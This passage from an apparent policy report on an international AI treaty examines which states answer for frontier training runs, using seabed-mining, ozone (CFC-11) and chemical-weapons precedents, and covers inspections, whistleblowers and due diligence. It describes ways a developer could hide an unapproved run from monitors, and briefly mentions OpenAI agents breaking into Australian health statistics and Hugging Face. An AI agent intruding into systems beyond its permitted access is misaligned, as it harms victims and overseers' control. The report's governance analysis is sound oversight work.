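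NORI wanted the inquiry suspended. On 18 July the Chamber instead ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its procedure and questions so that NORI could give a meaningful answer (*Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (ITLOS, 2026)). Within days, the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years. Several governments insisted that this did not prejudge the inquiry. Louisa Casson of Greenpeace, quoted in Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), called the extension a "dangerous precedent". The Council gave the commission until the end of the second part of the Authority's 2027 annual session to supply the explanations. NORI might therefore not learn exactly what it must answer until two years after the inquiry began.

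The American process has moved faster. By the end of September 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had certified one of TMC USA's exploration applications, an early step towards a licence. By then, conservation groups had also sued over the lack of public documents (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). A separate application is for both exploration and commercial mining, and the proposed mining area alone is about 65,000 square kilometres. On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on that application by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

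If TMC USA starts mining, no state clearly answers for it under the treaty. The United States is not a party. Nauru and Tonga sponsor its sister companies, NORI and TOML, so they answer for what those companies do, such as handing over data, but not for TMC USA's mining.

Article 139 of the convention gives parties a responsibility to ensure compliance by companies "effectively controlled by them or their nationals", and a Canadian company controls TMC USA. However, the Chamber read that article in 2011 as applying only to sponsoring states, reasoning that a company could carry out seabed activities only if a party sponsored it. TMC USA proposes to mine without a sponsor, which removes the basis for that reading. A court could now return to the literal text and hold that Canada must at least try to restrain the parent company, though no tribunal appears to have ruled on this.

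The equal standards in paragraph 159 did not help, because they apply only among parties and the company turned to a state outside the treaty. The sponsors' behaviour is also discouraging. In July 2026 the Council urged sponsoring states to report non-compliance by their contractors and what they had done about it. At the same session, Nauru welcomed the recommendation to extend NORI's contract. Nauru may have had good legal grounds, but a small state that depends on one company for income is poorly placed to investigate that company.

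### One training run and three countries

Suppose a company incorporated in the United States rents a data centre in a Gulf state, and its research team in London starts a training run there over the internet without seeking the approval that an AI treaty requires. The arrangement is plausible, since OpenAI is already a partner in a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. Which state answers for the run depends on the treaty's rule and on which countries have joined. In this table, Britain is always a party.

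| The treaty makes this state answer | All three have joined | The US has not joined | Neither the US nor the Gulf state has joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of incorporation | US | None | None |
| State of effective control | US | None | None |
| State where the data centre is | Gulf state | Gulf state | None |
| State where the team works | Britain | Britain | Britain |
| Both home state and data-centre state | US and Gulf state | Gulf state | None |
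| Sponsoring state, as on the seabed | US, if it agreed to sponsor | None | None |
| State where the company releases the model | Any party where it is released, but only afterwards | The same | The same |

Small changes in the company's structure alter these answers. If the company sets up a Gulf subsidiary to carry out the run, a rule based only on incorporation shifts the whole responsibility to the Gulf state. A control rule keeps it with the United States, and the seabed rule requires both states to sponsor. If a Gulf investment fund then bought most of the parent's voting shares, control might pass to the Gulf even if the chips and researchers stayed where they were.

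When two states are responsible, each can blame the other. The Gulf government could say that it saw only a tenant using a lot of electricity, and the United States could say that the run took place abroad. Joint and several liability prevents this from defeating a claim for compensation. The 1972 Liability Convention imposes it on states that launch a space object together, for the damage the object causes. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility.

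It suits a compliance committee less well, because the committee's main job is to get someone to correct a fault. If the London team skipped a safety test, the Gulf government could hardly have known, and a finding against that government would not improve the company's testing. Giving each state the duties it can perform would be fairer. The United States would license the company and check its records, while the Gulf state would identify large customers and be ready to cut them off. The treaty should also name one government to answer the committee's letters first, or each may wait for the other to reply.

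Holding Britain responsible for the whole run would be unreasonable if it controls neither the company nor the computers. But British officials can question the researchers, so the treaty could require Britain to help gather evidence. It could also require parties to forbid people on their territory from taking part in an unapproved run abroad. These duties would give the committee one government to address even in the cases in the table's last column.

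### Remote access to chips

A territorial rule works only if the host government knows who is using the computers. Chinese companies have used data centres in south-east Asia to rent Nvidia chips that they could not have imported into China. American export rules have governed where chips go much more than who uses them over the internet. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend the controls to remote access.

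The host can get some of the missing information from the cloud company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those customers' large AI training runs. An AI treaty could put a similar duty on every party that hosts enough chips for a covered run.

Customers can still hide behind resellers and shell companies. A developer could also divide one run among data centres in three countries, keeping each part below the treaty's threshold. No host would see a covered run, but the home state could add the parts together from the developer's records. If the home state is not a party, the treaty's secretariat could do this only if all three hosts also reported jobs below the threshold, which would require far more paperwork and disclose more of ordinary customers' business.

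### Moving to another country

Manus, a start-up founded in China that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry then said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export and investment rules. The ministry's response suggests that a former home state may still claim authority over a company after it moves its headquarters. Manus became known for agents built on other companies' models, so its move was easier than a frontier developer's would be.

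The largest developers would find it hard to leave their home country altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on American investors, American cloud companies and chips whose export the US government controls, and their senior researchers would have to agree to move. But a new subsidiary abroad costs very little, and a company can copy a finished model to another country in hours. A company trying to escape a strict government is therefore most likely to change its legal structure or the location of a single training run, while keeping its management where it is.

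A control test deals with most cases where a company changes its nationality only on paper. The International Law Commission adopted a careful version in its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection. A company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. But it counts as another state's national if people from that state control it, its management and financial control are both there, and it has no substantial business where it is incorporated. A shell company with only a letterbox would therefore lose the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, but a subsidiary with a real data centre and 200 engineers there would keep it. For AI, drafters should make control an additional ground for answerability, so that the parent company's government remains answerable even when the subsidiary has a real foreign office.

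The seabed rules also cover changes of sponsor. If a state ends its sponsorship, the company has a notice period, normally six months, to find a new sponsor, and the old sponsor remains bound by obligations that arose earlier. An AI treaty could likewise keep the old home state answerable for models trained before a move, and for any training run in progress, until another party formally takes over. Without that rule, a company could announce a move during an investigation and leave the committee with no state to question.

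### Developers based outside the treaty

These rules help little if the United States stays out, but parties could still control what American developers do on their territory. A treaty could require a host government to refuse a covered run by a developer whose home state has not joined, unless the host takes on the home state's duties for that run. To host such a run, the Gulf state would have to obtain the company's safety records as a condition of the lease. Wealthy hosts might accept this to attract the business, though a government that has spent billions on a data centre may be as reluctant as Nauru to question its main tenant.

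An AI treaty could require the same safety approval for every covered model released in a party's market, wherever the developer is based. MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, sets a precedent by requiring parties to apply its rules to ships from non-parties so that these get "no more favourable treatment". Port inspectors can therefore hold a ship to MARPOL's standards even if its flag state never accepted them. Treating domestic and foreign models alike would also make the approval requirement easier to defend under trade law.

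Negotiators could combine incorporation, control and territory in one clause:

> A developer is under a party's jurisdiction if it or any company that controls it is incorporated there, or if the developer carries out any part of a covered training run there. Each such party is responsible for the measures within its own power. The state where the controlling company is incorporated shall answer the committee's questions first. If that state has not joined, the party hosting the largest share of the run shall answer first.

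If the United States remained outside the treaty, no state would answer under this clause for a training run that an American company carried out in Texas. Parties could keep the resulting model off their markets, but the company could still use it internally to develop the next one.

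## How a case is opened and the facts obtained

Even after a treaty settles which government is responsible for a training run, someone has to tell the committee that the run took place. Suppose a company starts an unapproved run above the treaty's threshold and records it internally as several smaller experiments. A few dozen employees know it is a single run, but the licensing authority has only the company's reports, and other governments have even less information.

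### Who can open a case

The company's home government can report itself, as Russia did over ozone in 1995. Russia could see that its factories were going to miss the deadline, but a government that doesn't know about the training run can't report it, and one that discovers it late would also have to admit that its inspectors missed it. Governments will mostly report shortfalls in their own work, such as a licensing law that has stalled in parliament.

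Another party can complain, but this rarely happens. *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* counts twelve such cases in the whole field. States brought nine under the Espoo Convention, which requires them to assess environmental effects across borders, and one under the Kyoto Protocol. The other two came under the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public rights to environmental information and a say in decisions. All nine Espoo cases were between neighbours. In 2019, for example, Montenegro complained about small hydropower plants that Albania was building on a river they share.

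The Kyoto case shows how easily a complaint can fail on a technicality. In 2006 South Africa, acting for the developing countries' group at the UN, complained that fifteen countries were six months late with their progress reports. The rules were unclear on whether a state could complain on behalf of a group, or against several states at once. The committee's facilitative branch also objected that South Africa had not named the countries and had supplied too little supporting information. It dropped the matter without examining whether the reports were late, except for Latvia and Slovenia, which had since filed theirs. An AI treaty should explicitly allow one complaint to name several parties, since a single training run may involve three countries.

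Governments have other reasons not to complain. A complaint looks hostile, and the accused state may retaliate by examining the complainant's own record. The complainant often cannot take part once the case has begun, and may get only a recommendation. It also needs evidence, which is why only directly affected states have made much use of the procedure. Australia could have supplied logs of the OpenAI agent's intrusion into its health statistics. But an unapproved training run has no foreign victim until something goes wrong, and a government that learned of the run from spies might not want to reveal its source.

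A secretariat or committee can act without these diplomatic worries. But under the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement, it depends on what governments submit or fail to submit, so it readily detects late reports but has difficulty detecting false ones.

The Aarhus Convention also lets members of the public write to its committee. The committee has received about 200 of these communications, compared with two complaints by states. It rejects any that are anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable, and considers whether the person could have gone to a national court. It can keep a person's name confidential if they fear punishment.

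That record probably overstates how much public access would help in AI cases. People who use the Aarhus procedure usually know about the breach because they suffered it, for example when a ministry refused them documents about a new road. Hardly anyone could know about a disguised training run except the AI company's employees, its auditors and technicians at the data centre, so public access would mainly help by letting these insiders reach the committee.

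| Who opens the case | What usually prompts it | If only the company knows of the run |
|---|---|---|
| The state itself | It expects to miss a target | No case |
| Another party | Harm on its own territory | No case, unless the run causes an incident or spies discover it |
| Secretariat or committee | Late, missing or inconsistent reports | A case only if other records contradict the company's |
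| Member of the public | Personal experience or inside knowledge | A case if an insider comes forward |

The last two routes are likely to meet resistance. One Paris negotiator, interviewed for *State-to-State Procedures*, recalled that letting non-governmental organisations open cases was "completely unacceptable for many". A more modest rule would let anyone send information to the secretariat, which would decide whether it was reliable enough to open a case. Governments would not face cases brought directly by campaign groups, and an engineer could still report information.

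### The illegal CFC-11

The closest precedent for a company's hidden breach comes from the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. It required rich countries to stop producing CFC-11, a chlorofluorocarbon once used to make insulating foam, by 1996 and developing countries to stop by 2010. In May 2018 scientists from the American agency NOAA and several European universities reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere only about half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The measurements suggested that someone in East Asia was making CFC-11 again.

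*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes how the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group based in Britain, then made covert inquiries in China and tested samples it had bought online. It found CFC-11 in a chemical mixture used to make rigid foam. According to EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*, more than 85% of the companies it surveyed confirmed that they used the chemical. EIA estimated that this use caused emissions of 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2017, which was within the scientists' range.

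The motive was to save money. China had started phasing out the legal substitute, HCFC-141b, in 2013, as the protocol required, and had recently tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings. Both changes raised the substitute's price. China kept about 50 registered producers of ozone-depleting chemicals under strict quotas and inspected them often, but the foam industry consisted of many small firms that officials checked much less. Inspectors had neither the equipment nor the procedures to look for a chemical they thought was no longer in use.

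EIA sent its leads to the Chinese authorities in June and early July 2018, then published its report just before the parties' working group met in Vienna. The disclosures went to the top of the agenda, as EIA's *Exposé of illegal CFC-11 in China* (2018) recounts. China's delegates said officials had followed up on all 19 firms EIA had named. They had found no sign of CFC-11 at nine, were waiting for test results from one and were still investigating the other nine. The delegation called EIA's methods illegal and urged the other parties to condemn its "baseless accusations".

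The government changed its position within a few months. Between August and October 2018 its inspectors visited 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in products from ten firms and discovered two production sites with 29.9 tonnes. EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2018) welcomed the campaign as unprecedented. In November China told the parties that its system for monitoring these chemicals was "extremely weak".

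The seizures were far too small to explain the emissions. EIA's lowest estimate for a single year is more than 300 times the amount found at the two sites. The comparison is rough, because a raid finds only what is there on the day and a secret workshop can sell its output within weeks. But in 2021 EIA still considered that China's enforcement data did not account for the scale of the problem.

In May 2019 a second study in *Nature*, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to estimate emissions from eastern China. They were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, most of which came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces, made up at least 40–60% of the global rise. The study could not locate the rest, partly because much of Asia, Africa and South America had no suitable monitoring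 stations.

China ran a second inspection campaign that summer, using portable detectors. It also set up a hotline that paid for tips and required companies to register more of their dealings in ozone-depleting chemicals. It clarified that its penalties for unlicensed production covered banned substances. In March 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of an insulation company to ten months in prison and fined the company 700,000 yuan, or about $100,000. The company had bought about 850 tonnes of CFC-11 in less than two years, far more than inspectors had found at the two production sites in 2018.

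Emissions then fell, according to two papers in *Nature* in February 2021. Global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes (plus or minus 6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to about their level before the rise. Eastern China's emissions in 2019 were 10,000 tonnes (plus or minus 3,000) below their 2014–2017 average. Yang credits the inspections, and they very likely helped. But emissions of carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient of CFC-11, had started to fall in the region one or two years earlier, so some producers may have stopped before the inspections began.

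### Why nobody found China in non-compliance

The parties adopted two decisions during the affair, and neither mentions China. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3* of November 2018, they asked the treaty's expert panels to investigate and all parties to report "any potential deviations from compliance". A year later in Rome, delegates argued until late on the last day about whether to name a country, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *31st Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2019). They settled on general wording in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, which asks "any party" that learns it has exceeded its CFC-11 limit to explain the circumstances without undue delay.

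At the same meeting, Patrick McInerney, the Australian president of the Implementation Committee, reported that all parties were in compliance. This was 18 months after the first study and six months after the second. That week the parties elected China to the committee for two years from January 2020. Yang concluded in 2024 that China had avoided "formal attribution and penalty".

One reason is that China had reported no production above its limit, so the secretariat had no excess to ask about. Scientists can measure CFC-11 in the air, but those measurements don't directly show production or consumption, which the protocol limits, because old foam and refrigerators also leak the gas. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reported that the treaty's scientific panel "stopped short of identifying national sources" in November 2018. The treaty's technical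 panel considered new production the most likely explanation but did not say who was responsible (its findings are described in Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*).

The production sites that China itself found might have been enough to open a case, since its limit for CFC-11 was zero. In Rome the United States asked whether China had amended its reports to include the illegal production. But the protocol lets a party subtract whatever it destroys, so chemicals that inspectors seize and destroy need not count towards the total. Any CFC-11 that the workshops had already sold would count, but someone would have to prove how much they had sold.

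Another party could have opened a case on the atmospheric evidence, but none did. The meeting records give no reason. China was cooperating by then, and a formal complaint might have ended that cooperation without producing more evidence. The parties also had other ways to apply pressure. In Vienna, Samoa's delegate warned that small islands' efforts would be wasted if large producers did not comply. Japan's delegate said it might be hard to keep paying at the same level into the treaty's fund, of which China is the largest recipient.

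Informal pressure therefore worked quite well without a finding. But it depended on scientists and campaigners who had no role in the compliance procedure, and one party found it alarming that outsiders had caught the problem. The first paper appeared about five years after the illegal emissions began, and it took another year to identify two provinces, which would be far too slow for AI.

The parties have repaired the system slowly. By 2026 they had reported 31 cases of illegal production or consumption under the Rome decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In 2024 they approved $400,000 to assess sites for new monitoring stations, and they were still discussing regional monitoring in July 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*). EIA (2025) notes that nobody independently checks whether a party's licensing system meets the treaty's requirements. The treaty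 requires a licence for exports, but a secretariat review of 100 national systems found only 70 that explicitly required one. Papers for the committee's 2025 meeting still used the parties' own data to identify excess production and consumption, as the Ozone Secretariat always had.

### Evidence of a training run

An AI treaty would have less physical evidence to start from. CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century and spreads around the world, so a station in Hawaii can detect emissions from a factory in Shandong. A training run releases nothing comparable. Its electricity use doesn't identify it, because everything else in a data centre uses electricity too.

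Satellite images and electricity bills can reveal a large new data centre, but they cannot show that a customer used a small part of it for an unapproved training run. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take about a month on 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed. The chips would draw roughly 15 megawatts, including cooling, and would be well under 1% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

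The committee would have to combine several imperfect records.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and transfers | Manufacturers, customs offices | Who owns enough computing power | Smuggling and resale; nothing about use |
| Data-centre usage records | Cloud companies | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Training can look like other heavy use |
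| Training logs | The developer | The size and dates of a run, and the tests done | The developer can edit or delete them |
| A released model | Anyone | Its abilities, and a rough idea of the computing power behind it | Nothing about models kept in-house |
| Incident reports | The developer, and sometimes the victim | What went wrong | They come after the event |
| Insiders' accounts | Employees and contractors | Concealment and intent | Fear of dismissal; honest mistakes |

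These records are most useful when different people keep them. In the CFC-11 case, atmospheric measurements contradicted the governments' figures, and EIA's samples suggested where the difference came from. In the case of the disguised training run, a cloud company's records could show 10,000 chips working together for a month in which the developer reported only small experiments. Someone would have to compare the two sets of records, so the treaty should oblige national authorities to collect both and give the secretariat a summary it can check. Google owns its data centres as well as its AI laboratory, so no independent cloud company would have records to compare with Google's own, and inspections would matter more.

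The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a full record of the run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and rerun short stretches of the training to see whether the snapshots matched the record. A developer could then hide a large run only by keeping many chips away from the inspectors, so the scheme also needs a register of chips. It would come closer than anything else to replacing the atmospheric measurements, but it requires changes to the hardware or its built-in software, and governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with either.

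Incident reports need no new technology. Laws in California and New York already require them, and an AI treaty could require the national authority to pass each serious report to the secretariat within, say, seven days. That deadline would give a government less time to decide that an embarrassing report was not serious. Victims should be able to report too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim had its own evidence of the attack and its own reasons for wanting an investigation.

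### Inspecting private sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that international inspectors can routinely enter private companies' premises. In the years before the pandemic, the convention's agency, the OPCW, carried out about 241 industrial inspections a year. The company's government must make it admit the inspectors. National officials accompany the inspectors, who compare the plant and its records with the government's declarations and check that nobody is making chemical weapons there.

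Inspectors give more notice when the risk is lower. A plant that handles chemicals such as BZ gets at least 48 hours, and one that makes phosgene and similar industrial chemicals gets 120. The convention also limits how often inspectors may visit each site in the second group. The system is predictable enough for companies to accept, and many plants pass an inspection every few years without much publicity.

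But routine inspections reach only the plants that governments declare. For secret sites, the convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the agency's 41-member Executive Council within 12 hours can stop the inspection. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A challenge inspection has the same drawback as a state's complaint to an environmental committee, and a search that finds nothing would also embarrass the state that demanded it.

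Delay would also do more harm in AI inspections. An inspected state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before it must let them inside the site's perimeter. Chemical production leaves traces in pipes and drains that are hard to remove in that time, but an AI developer could delete its training logs and move the finished model abroad in an afternoon. The convention's rules for protecting secrets on site also allow the host to log off its computers, which would leave inspectors at a data centre with little to examine besides the server racks.

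For these reasons an AI treaty should rely on frequent routine visits to all large data centres, chosen partly at random, and keep challenge inspections as a last resort. Inspectors would mainly check usage records against the machines. Companies that rent chips would have to agree in their contracts to let the data centre disclose those records.

American law would complicate inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for constitutional limits on searches, and officials in the United States need a warrant if a company will not let inspectors in. A judge can quickly issue a warrant for a site already subject by law to routine inspection. A warrant to search an undeclared building based on a foreign government's allegation would be harder to get.

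### Protecting trade secrets

AI developers have good reason to fear leaks from an international inquiry. A thief who copies an AI model can use it immediately, while one who copies the recipe for a chemical must still build a factory. The OPCW requires its staff to sign secrecy agreements, classifies the information it receives and has a commission to settle disputes about leaks. But under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the organisation is not liable if a member of its staff breaches confidentiality. A developer whose model might be worth tens of billions of dollars will want stronger protection.

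The best protection is to collect less information. To decide whether the disguised run broke the treaty, the committee needs to know its dates, how much computing power it used, and whether anyone had approved it. The committee doesn't need a copy of the model or its training data. If inspectors have to examine the model itself, they could do so on the company's own machines, using agreed software that releases only the result. Safety test results are harder to handle because they might describe how to make the model do something dangerous. The committee could see only whether the model had passed, and a few inspectors with security clearance could review the details.

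The committee's membership also affects whether secrets stay confidential. Members of the ozone committee represent governments, and *State-to-State Procedures* notes that a member who is a civil servant may be obliged to pass information home. If an AI committee worked like that, a Chinese official could read about OpenAI's training methods and an American one about DeepSeek's. The Paris Agreement's committee is a better model, since its members serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. But few governments would trust a rival's citizen with a secret because of a signed declaration. It would be safer for technical staff to see the evidence and give members only their conclusions. The OPCW already lets a state reject individual inspectors in advance, and an AI treaty would need the same rule.

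Secrecy claims can also be excuses. An AI treaty should list the records the committee may request, so that a company cannot demand the legal basis for each question, as NORI did in the seabed inquiry. If a government says an item is too sensitive to hand over, it should have to offer another way to settle the same question.

### Whistleblowers

Employees are the most likely source of information about the disguised run, and they take the greatest risk by speaking. California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing staff who assess critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger, and requires an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Unlike these laws, China's hotline for ozone-depleting chemicals offered rewards.

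These laws protect people who report to national authorities or within their company, but do little for someone who writes to an international committee. A 2016 American statute protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. It doesn't list a treaty's secretariat, so an OpenAI engineer who sent the secretariat training logs could face a lawsuit. A Chinese engineer who did so could be prosecuted for leaking state secrets. The treaty should therefore require each party to protect people who contact the secretariat just as it protects those who contact its own officials.

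A treaty clause cannot guarantee that a government will keep its word. Belarus dissolved Ecohome, an environmental group that had taken complaints to the Aarhus committee, and in 2021 the parties to the convention suspended some of the country's rights under it. They also created a special rapporteur who can intervene quickly when people face retaliation for using their rights under the convention. Belarus left the convention the following year. Secrecy protects an engineer in a country like that better than the law does, so the secretariat should accept anonymous tips even though the Aarhus committee does not.

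An anonymous tip is weak evidence, because a rival or an angry former employee could send a false one and the secretariat cannot question the sender. The secretariat should treat a tip as a reason to ask for particular records, and should not base a finding on the tip alone. This suits insiders, who may be able to say which logs to request without copying them.

### When the accused government controls the evidence

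Almost everything in the inquiry would still go through the government under review, which passes on the committee's questions, escorts the inspectors and decides what counts as a national secret. The ozone committee may gather information on a party's territory only if that party invites it. China eventually invited foreign experts to a seminar in Beijing, and EIA to discuss enforcement, but Chinese officials carried out the factory inspections and counted the results.

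Governments have two different reasons to hold back evidence. A government that did not know about the run may be embarrassed, but it has been deceived too and may welcome help against the company. A government that encouraged the run, or plans to use the model for its armed forces, will want the inquiry to fail. At first the committee will not know which kind of government it is dealing with.

International courts have not been very bold about missing evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a victim may rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence when another state has exclusive control of the territory. But in the Srebrenica case Serbia supplied minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and the Court declined to order the full text. It merely noted Bosnia's suggestion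 that it could draw its own conclusions. A compliance committee has less authority than that court, so the treaty itself would have to say what follows from a refusal:

> The secretariat shall open a case when reliable information from any source suggests that a covered training run took place without approval. The party concerned shall, within 24 hours, order the developer to preserve its records, and shall answer the secretariat's questions within 30 days. If the party withholds records or refuses access to a site, and offers no other adequate way to settle the question, the committee may draw reasonable conclusions from the refusal.

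The order to preserve records is urgent because logs are easy to delete. It should also go to the cloud company, which has less to hide and keeps its own copy of the usage data. The rule on refusals should apply only to the government's own decisions. If a judge has blocked the request, or the company deleted its logs before the order arrived, the government has not refused, and the committee should instead ask what the government had done beforehand to make sure such records would survive.

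## How to judge whether the state did enough

Once the committee has established that a company carried out an unapproved training run, it has to decide whether the company's government did anything wrong. International courts have faced the same problem in cases about mines, massacres and poaching. Their reasoning suggests seven questions, in this order:

1. What did the company do?
2. Was its conduct an act of the state?
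3. If not, what duty did the state have?
4. What did the state know, and what should it have known?
5. What could it have done?
6. What did it do?
7. Did it enforce its own rules?

The order of the questions matters because answering an early one can make later ones unnecessary. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice asked whether the massacre was Serbia's own act, then whether Serbia had been an accomplice, and then whether Serbia had done enough to prevent it. The Court reasoned that a state that takes part in genocide cannot have met its duty to prevent it. Likewise, if the committee finds that a ministry ordered a training run, it does not need to study the ministry's inspections.

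The Court said that a state could be responsible for a genocide and, separately, for failing to punish the people who committed it. Likewise, if officials ordered a run that violated their own country's licensing law, the state could be responsible both for the run and for taking no action against those involved.

The Court's question about accomplices also arises with AI. An accomplice actively helps and knows what the help is for, while a state can breach a duty to prevent by failing to act on a danger it should have noticed. A government that supplied chips for a training run it knew was unapproved would be knowingly helping. But the general rule on assistance only covers help from one state to another, so an AI treaty would need its own ban on states helping companies break the rules.

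If the answer to the third question is an obligation of result, the run itself puts the state in breach and the committee can stop there. If the answer is an obligation to ensure, which requires only effort, the committee also needs answers to the last four questions.

### What the state knew

In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. Britain argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The International Court of Justice (1949) found the evidence too weak for such a grave charge and never established who had laid them. It then considered the narrower question of whether Albania had known the mines were there.

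The Court held that a state does not necessarily know about everything that happens on its territory, and that controlling the territory does not shift the burden of proof. But other states may ask it for an explanation, and it cannot just reply that it knows nothing. It may have to explain how it used its means of investigation. By the same reasoning, a government could not end an inquiry into a training run by writing that it did not know about the run. It would have to tell the committee which data centres its inspectors had visited and which records they had read.

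The Court treated Albania's own behaviour as part of the evidence that it knew about the mines. Albania had watched the channel closely, and in May 1946 its coastal forces had fired towards British cruisers. After the explosions it protested about British ships in its waters but not about the mines, and it opened no investigation, although Greece immediately appointed a commission.

The Court also sent experts to the coast to find out whether lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. On a moonless night in January 1949, a blacked-out ship 27 metres long sailed past one of the lookout points. Observers there heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570 metres. The minelayers must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore and spent at least two hours in the area. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

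An AI committee could run a similar test. Its technical staff could disguise a large training run at a cooperating data centre and ask inspectors to look for it with the methods the government had used. If most of them found it within a day, the government would have trouble explaining how its own inspectors had missed the real one. If none did, the government's claim of ignorance would be much more believable.

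In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice had to decide what Albania actually knew, and it accepted only inferences that left no room for reasonable doubt. A duty of due diligence can also cover what a state should have known. In the Srebrenica case, the Court held that the duty to act begins when a state learns, or "should normally have learned", of a serious risk of genocide. It found that the authorities in Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the risk, though it did not find that they had been certain genocide was coming. The evidence included a visit on 14 July 1995 by the EU negotiator Carl Bildt, who told President Milošević of his serious concern.

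A warning can have the same effect in an AI case. Suppose an engineer tells the licensing authority that her company is splitting up its records to hide a large run. She could be wrong, and the authority need not shut the company down on her word, but from then on it can't claim that it had no reason to investigate.

### What the state could have done

The main authority is paragraph 430 of the Srebrenica judgment. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, and the first thing to examine is its "capacity to influence effectively" the people causing the danger. That capacity depends on the state's distance from the events, its political and other links to those people, and what international law allows it to do.

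Serbia had closer political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces than any other state did, so the Court expected more of it, even though the massacre took place in another country. Similarly, the United States might have more influence than a Gulf host over an American company's training run in the Gulf. To judge that influence, the committee would look at licences, government contracts, chip exports and loans. A government's power to cancel a contract is relevant to whether it did enough, although that power does not make the company's run an act of the state.

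A government does not have to break into servers in another country, because international law forbids that. But under the general law of treaties, a state cannot use its national law to excuse failing to perform a treaty. A government whose parliament has never passed an AI law therefore can't defend itself by saying it had no legal power to stop the company.

Time also limits what a state can do. Albania's lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, so even if the mines had been laid only the night before, the coastal authorities could still have sent a warning. In the AI case, the committee should find out when officials first had grounds to act and how much of the run remained at that point.

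Under paragraph 430, a state is not excused by proving that its best efforts would have failed. The Court reasoned that such a claim is generally difficult to prove, and that several states acting together might have succeeded where one would not. A government without inspectors therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that a clever company would have deceived any it hired.

The judgment has limits as a precedent. The Court said it was interpreting only the Genocide Convention and that the content of a duty to prevent depends on each treaty's wording. It also said a state is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take the measures in its power. Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, takes this to mean that only manifest breaches count. That might be a sensible threshold for a court asked to hold a state responsible over a genocide, but it is too high for a committee meant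 to correct problems early.

The UN's published text of the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion repeats the test almost word for word but leaves out "manifestly". An AI treaty should leave it out too.

The climate opinion also takes account of differences in states' means. A state that lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it may not be in breach if it fails to take preventive measures. But limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption. The Court expects states to use readily available technology that can deal with a risk, taking account of its cost. If a reliable, affordable tool for recording what AI chips are doing came on the market, the United States or China would have to explain why it had not required developers to install it.

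### Laws and enforcement

Governments tend to answer questions about diligence by sending copies of their laws. A case between the Philippines and China shows why a committee should also ask for evidence that those laws are enforced. Chinese fishing boats had been taking sea turtles and giant clams from disputed reefs in the South China Sea. According to Eco-Business' *South China Sea ruling slams China for poaching, reef destruction*, the tribunal found no evidence that China had taken any steps to enforce its rules against the poachers. Armed government vessels had protected the poachers. The tribunal concluded that China "was aware of, tolerated, protected, and failed to prevent" the harvesting (quoted in The Diplomat, 2016).

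The Philippines also complained about fishing with explosives and cyanide, but the tribunal in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016) was more cautious about this complaint. It noted scant evidence of these methods over the previous decade, or of Philippine complaints about them, and said this suggested that China might have taken measures to prevent them. So the tribunal did not assume that a government which tolerated one kind of illegal fishing had tolerated every kind. A committee should be equally specific, because a government can be strict about reporting incidents but careless about training runs.

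Drawing inferences from missing evidence, as the tribunal did, would be riskier in AI because a hidden training run leaves very little trace. A decade without evidence of one might mean only that nobody had looked.

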